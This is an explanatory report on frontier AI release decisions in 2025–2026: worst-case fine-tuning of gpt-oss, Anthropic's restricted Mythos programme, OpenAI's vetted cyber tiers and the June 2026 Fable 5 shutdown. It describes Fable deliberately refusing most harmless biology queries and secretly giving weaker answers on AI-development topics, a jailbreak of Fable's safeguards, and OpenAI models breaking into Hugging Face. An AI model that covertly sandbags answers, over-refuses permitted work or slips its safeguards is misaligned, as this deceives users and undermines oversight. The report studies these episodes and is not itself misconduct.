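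In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The test's creators admitted that it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its results also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws assumed a stable balance between attack and defence, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

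### Testing the worst case

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model can do once somebody has altered it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, therefore altered gpt-oss-120b themselves. They fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

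OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like OpenAI's open-weight one from scratch. They first asked whether the attacker's altered version would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question, the only one about marginal risk, was whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other models.

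For comparison the team used OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below High, and three Chinese open-weight models: an updated R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology results were mixed:

- On a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, no model reached the median human expert's score of 42%.
- On a similar test with unpublished procedures, every model fell below 36.4%, the mark that OpenAI set from the scores of 12 experts with doctorates.
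- On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to look up, every model beat 63%, a strong individual expert's score, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved when their most common answers were combined.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all the biology tests. The exception was the multiple-choice test, where Wallace and colleagues found it one point ahead of o3. In the model card's results, which are for a slightly later version of the model, o3 scored higher on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those, the altered model did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than the updated R1.

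The hacking version improved little. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching copied code, but would risk discovery on a live system.

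OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. The team fine-tuned only its own model. The Chinese models would probably have scored higher if fine-tuned too, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the conclusion. The comparison with o3 is weaker support. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model, but OpenAI can ban people who misuse o3 but not those who misuse gpt-oss.

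The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's precautions. The company had roughly halved some of the biology material in the training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in this way. Other researchers have had more success removing harmful material altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which this approach resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

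### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Because of the review, for example, OpenAI replaced a faulty version of the laboratory-procedures test that had made models look better than they were.

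The reviewers did not repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment and expertise to do so. METR (2025) says it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and that it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI required METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and final papers. METR said its conclusions did not change.

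METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but they cannot check how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the weights.

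### A moving baseline

The result of a marginal-risk test depends on what other companies have already released, so gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step in June than it did in August. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek's updated R1, which SecureBio found somewhat weaker than gpt-oss in biology. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It said these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models.

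Judging a model by how much risk it adds to those already released gives cautious labs a reason to wait, since another lab's release can make their own look harmless. It also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone who uses this test. Thinking Machines, an American lab, also applied it in 2026. A lab that releases later is right that its model adds little, because withholding it would not remove the others from the internet. But a lab can make this argument only after another has published a comparable model without it.

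Small steps also add up, as in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Suppose ten labs in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the previous best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Each could truthfully report a small added risk, yet the last model would score 40 points above the starting level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect. Wallace and colleagues also recognised it, and wrote that developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High threshold would eventually stop the series, if labs keep to it after a competitor has passed it.

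Zhang, writing at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that two labs can reach different estimates of marginal risk for similar models because they imagine different attackers. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker's skills, money, time and organisation before testing. OpenAI did some of this, but its scenario had gaps. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider a biology company that retrained gpt-oss at great expense for honest purposes and then published the result for others to build on.

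Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open weights are safe. Developers can see little of what people do with a downloaded model, and the most dangerous uses may be rare.

### Reception and what followed

Developers mostly welcomed gpt-oss. On release day, Simon Willison published a post titled "OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good". Hugging Face was equally positive in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), though the models did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Advocates of fuller openness had less reason to be pleased, because OpenAI did not release the training data or training code.

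On the safety side, the worst-case study won more approval than the release itself. The study set a higher standard than counting refusals, and OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models. But METR's complaint about the unpublished thresholds remained, and Zhang emphasised the study's finding that gpt-oss could add some biological capability, while OpenAI had emphasised that the addition was small.

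OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a much narrower version of the same models for sorting harmful content. The following spring, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user of the company's forum asked for a new general model and suggested that OpenAI distil it from GPT-5.5. The language models that OpenAI lists among its releases from late September to early November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, are all closed. By then Meta's Muse Spark Open led the American open-weight models, so OpenAI had not kept gpt-oss close to the frontier as its closed models advanced.

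## Who should get a model judged too dangerous for the public?

The disputes over GPT-2, Llama and gpt-oss were mostly about who could download a model's weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic raised the question of who could use a model at all. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Selected organisations would instead use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software before hostile groups had a model as good at exploiting them. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released their leading closed models.

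### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview showed that AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

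Anthropic described three examples, and developers had already fixed the flaws in all of them. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old mistake that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The Linux example is the most worrying, because developers may leave a minor flaw unfixed if it does little harm by itself.

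Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Any lab that makes its models much better at programming should therefore expect similar skills. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon and presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders.

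### Partners, terms and price

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners could scan their own and open-source code, and were to share as much as they could of what they learned. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

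Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organisations if shared equally. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At that price, the full $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they paid for its own service. The company also donated $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software.

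On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a group with many more suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and Australia.

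### Complaints that access was too narrow

Critics immediately accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, as OpenAI had been accused of doing with GPT-2. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Urwin's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* left open whether it was extreme caution or "ingenious marketing". Telling companies that a product is too powerful to sell makes them want it, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for access. But Anthropic did not entirely control the publicity. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that word of the model's dangers first got out when a badly configured website exposed a draft blog post. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model.

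Outsiders could check the warning only in part. Anthropic published technical details for some of the flaws that developers had fixed, so a programmer could see the mistake in the old code. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of the details. Changing a single letter of the text gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When Anthropic eventually publishes the details, readers can compute the hash themselves and confirm that the text existed in April. This prevents the company from inventing or improving its findings afterwards. The hash does not show how serious the flaws were, how many false alarms the model raised, or what a cheaper model would have found.

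The complaint about favouring large American companies is easier to support. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, so they had a tool that their competitors lacked. Axios observed that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models.

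Anthropic has a good argument for choosing partners whose software is widely used. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. The argument is weaker for a bank, because fixing its internal code mainly protects the bank and its customers.

The people who maintain small open-source projects, often unpaid, had less to gain from the launch. They could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme for open source, and the Linux Foundation represented some of their interests. But the June extension favoured organisations whose failure would affect enormous numbers of people, and the maintainer of a small but important library may be unable to prove its importance or meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools,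 but it had admitted about 200 by then.

Foreign regulators had a similar difficulty. A bank supervisor has to judge whether banks could withstand attacks by a model like Mythos, and a press release gives too little information for that. The June extension helped companies abroad more than officials, and it later changed. Mythos 5.1 came out in September, and until October only certain vetted American organisations could use it, according to Park's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on the South Korean PyTorch forum.

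A shortage of computing capacity could also have kept access narrow, whatever Anthropic thought of the danger. Mythos Preview was expensive, and the April announcement does not mention capacity. A shortage could explain the first two months, but it fits badly with the period since June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current public Fable and the current restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, and Mythos now costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the Preview. Anthropic evidently has the chips to serve the model to everyone, but it still restricts use of the model without the safeguards.

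### Complaints that access was too wide

Others thought that 50 organisations were already too many, or that 200 would be. The White House reportedly resisted an expansion in the spring. In June, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others for several weeks to prepare the expansion.

The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into unauthorised use of Mythos through an outside supplier's systems. If the report is right, vetting failed as it had with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but Anthropic, unlike Meta, could cut off the intruders' access.

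The risk of an outsider getting access rises quickly with the number of member organisations. If each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Nobody knows the real figure for each organisation, and some breaches would do little harm, but an outsider would almost certainly get into a programme large enough to satisfy the critics who wanted wider access.

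Some security companies think the worry about attackers is misplaced, because criminals will use whatever AI they can get. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, as saying, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His company had just gained access through Anthropic's verification programme and had a reason to praise it. He is right that criminals don't ask permission, but in April they could not download anything like Mythos, and attackers are at a disadvantage while they have only weaker models.

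### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's own restrictions

Altman made his remark about marketing in April, and on 30 April OpenAI tightened access to its own cyber models. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TechCrunch's headline: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too." On 7 May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an AI-written news article, mentioned the criticism and the launch together in its headline.

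The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February, two months before Mythos (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026)), so it had not copied the idea of vetting from Anthropic. It had also been more generous with access. In mid-April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify large numbers of defenders with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations.

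The two companies were also restricting different things. Anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had come out two weeks before GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said it had trained the cyber version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. Anthropic had kept the capability itself from the public, even in a model that would refuse some requests.

That difference soon narrowed as each company moved toward the other's approach. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with filters, to the public, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5. Altman had mocked the safety reason for holding back a model in April, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI delayed its own next model, Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

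### How OpenAI's Trusted Access works

The May 2026 version, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), had three levels of access, which differed in which requests the model would fulfill. OpenAI illustrated them with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

At the default level, anyone can use GPT-5.5 for ordinary programming, including reviewing code for mistakes. When asked to write an exploit for the React flaw, it refuses and offers to write a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version.

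Verified defenders get GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. For them, the same request produces a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, which a company might want in order to check that its fix works. The model still blocks requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems, and it refuses to try the exploit on a live website.

GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that last request. In OpenAI's example, it wrote a tool for attacking the live address, tested it on the practice server, and took control of that server. This is useful for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, but a criminal would make the same request. The request alone does not reliably show who owns the address, so OpenAI relies on checking customers beforehand, monitoring what they do, and limiting the approved uses.

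OpenAI set further conditions in its help pages. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others, and buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI decides who gets it partly by how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security of the internet, a criterion that leaves the company wide discretion.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's best general model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen security requests, though the model itself may still refuse them. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

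OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes figures on how often each model carries out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting round a login:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

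OpenAI devised and ran the test, and the figures measure the model's willingness to help more than its skill. Still, they support the complaint, which Axios also reported, that defenders kept running into refusals. Even the customers OpenAI trusted most had been refused on more than four in ten of these requests. The Blue level makes almost no difference to such work. It is meant for people who analyse malicious software or respond to break-ins, and anyone whose job involves attacking systems needs Red.

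Vetting customers also does nothing to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's announcement came soon after its models broke into Hugging Face, though the company said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users did not intend. It advised customers to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to review the models' actions.

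### Anthropic's verification programmes now

In mid-April, Anthropic started its own Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work was interrupted by the filters on its Opus models. In AppSec Santa's account, the writer was blocked one morning and approved the same afternoon. People still needed a place in Glasswing to use Mythos.

Anthropic merged the two on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most security work because the skills to repair a flaw also help to exploit it. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, depending on their tier. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December.

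| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
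| Specialized Access | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify if it has a recognised accreditation or was recently credited in public with discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and supply a client reference or similar evidence. No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

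The new rules meet several of the objections raised in April. A lone researcher or a volunteer maintainer can now get Mythos, at least for defensive work, and can expect an answer within days. Foreign organisations can apply too, but Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized access, the least restricted version. A European company that wants to use that version to test its own power grid therefore needs approval from an American company and the US government.

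Anthropic may restrict or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a refused applicant can apply again after seven days. In April the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work, but the decisions remain with Anthropic and, for the top tier, the government. People also objected when OpenAI decided for itself who could study GPT-2.

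Users also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, with exceptions for some customers. A security team's requests may describe unrepaired holes in its employer's systems, so the records would be valuable to a thief.

A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos 5.2's biological abilities, which Anthropic limits in the public Fable models. The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology, because a company can install a software fix overnight but nobody can protect human bodies from a new pathogen that quickly. The case for vetting biologists therefore depends almost entirely on keeping dangerous help away from people who might misuse it.

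Vetting now controls who can use a model without safeguards more than who can use any particular model. In Anthropic's tests on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated security tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Without those safeguards, any criminal who paid for Opus 5.5 would have had the better hacking tool. Park notes that Google made a similar arrangement, giving Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program before general release.

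### Did the restriction make software safer?

There is more evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous than Altman's phrase suggests. Anthropic reported that the model, without human guidance, had found nearly all of the flaws the company described in detail and written many of the exploits. The claim that it worked without guidance rests on Anthropic's word, but the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them, so at least those flaws were real.

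It is less clear that Glasswing's partners needed Mythos in particular. Mythos did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, on CyberGym, a test of security skills. But a test score does not show how much the partners would have found with a public model, a large budget and the same urgency.

The partners found many vulnerabilities. By June Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. In October Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times as large, because it had surveyed only some of its partners.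 That multiplier is a guess by the company that runs the programme, and the partners most willing to answer a survey may be those with the most to report.

The number of flaws discovered is also a poor measure of safety until somebody fixes them. The October totals count verified flaws and do not show how many have been repaired.

Companies such as Apple and Microsoft have paid staff who can fix the flaws they find in their own code, but open-source maintainers often have only a few spare hours a week. Each report takes time to read and verify before anyone can start fixing the flaw.

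In June, Anthropic had already called verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities the bottleneck, and some partners were using Mythos to write patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August, announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. In October, the company began offering those projects free regular scans by its strongest models, so maintainers can benefit from them without being vetted. But the credits and scans don't pay for maintainers' time, and scans alone make the queue of vulnerabilities waiting to be patched longer.

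Small maintainers lacked the people to handle the bug reports they already had, and giving all of them Mythos in April would have produced more. More money for repairs would probably have helped them more than earlier access, but Anthropic's offer that month was $4 million in cash and $100 million in credits.

When it announced the free scans on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In June, it had forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The early end of that range was December, about two months after the announcement.

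## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their strongest models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale, two months after deciding not to do so with Mythos Preview. Within hours, AI researchers criticized the company for secretly weakening some of the model's answers. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user because it feared that people could get round the model's safeguards. OpenAI also had a powerful new model ready that month and, at the government's request, first released it as a preview to about 20 companies.

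| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early government access to powerful models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 10 June | Anthropic apologises for hidden limits on Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
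| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

### One model under two names

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including the partners in Project Glasswing, and lifted some of the safeguards for them. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* gives the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship.

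Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

A stricter classifier lets fewer dangerous requests through but stops more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a very strict setting for Fable. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, but that average is a poor guide to the experience of people in the affected fields.

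Biologists had the most to complain about. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because, it said, helpful and harmful work can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

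That trade-off was reasonable for programmers, who got the model sooner, but it left biologists with little more than Opus 4.8. Even questions about symptoms or laboratory results could trigger the switch to the older model. The August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and school questions. Fable still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional researchers had to seek vetted access.

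The classifiers also made the model harder to evaluate. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their requests for 30 days.

### The limits that users could not see

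One paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card described a safeguard that worked differently from the others. If someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Fable would give a worse answer than it could, without telling the user. The affected subjects included AI chip design and the systems that spread a training run across many machines.

Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the request before the model read it, use fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic justified the limits by pointing out that recent models could speed up AI development and that its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

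Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the effect was not rare. If they accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have given weaker answers to about 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers do.

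The objections came from people who often disagree about openness. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, the researcher who later assessed Muse Spark Open, calling Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hamper people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

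Much of the anger was about the secrecy. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer without knowing it may spend days on it, or abandon a good idea because its test failed. The secrecy also affected customers whose answers were never weakened, since they could not be sure of that.

Other critics objected to the restriction whether or not users could see it. *Behold Mythos!* compared it to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival programs on Windows. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everybody else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. His objection is strong if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development, because that is most likely to happen at the lab with the best model, and Anthropic's limits could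 slow its competitors but not Anthropic itself.

Howard's proposed remedy was less convincing. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Howard's suggestion that the leading lab should let everyone but itself use its top model for frontier research. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". But a competitor a few months behind could use the model to catch up and then overtake the leading lab, which would advance the frontier again.

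In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, and that making such a safeguard robust takes time. Hiding the limits let Anthropic make them narrower, so it could launch sooner and block fewer innocent requests. Signal keeps its spam filter private for a similar reason, but that filter stops unwanted messages, while Anthropic's limits caused paying customers to receive bad advice that looked genuine.

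On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised that flagged requests about advanced AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

Anthropic kept the restriction, telling Fortune that a ban on using its models to build competitors was standard in the industry. It also cited national security, saying, for example, that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. His objection was still unanswered when the government took both models away from everyone.

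### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not cover Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models.

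The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The controls applied to people inside the United States because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it, which is called a "deemed export".

The directive did not mention American users, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A customer's location would not have established it, because Americans live abroad and foreigners live in the United States. Checking was even harder for API users, because an American company might have built Fable into a tool that its staff used in ten countries, and Anthropic would see only the company's account. Anthropic therefore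 switched off both models for everyone.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the directive came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and the model had identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

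Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every lab would stop all launches. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

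Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, though it said researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

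The government had some reason to worry even if the first result was harmless. Someone who gets past one safeguard may be able to extend the method to something worse, and officials could not rule that out in an evening. That was a reason for urgent testing, but it doesn't explain the focus on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same method. The Commerce Department probably targeted foreigners because export-control law was the quickest power available to it.

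The shutdown also alarmed some European lawmakers, who called Washington's power a "kill switch" and urged the European Union to secure its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable, which had more. Anthropic had relied on safeguards at the launch to make the model suitable for the public, but the government was more willing to trust known American users than the safeguards.

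The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

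Anthropic's own list of commitments went further. The company promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to send engineers to help with the tests. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power and dedicated staff for joint research.

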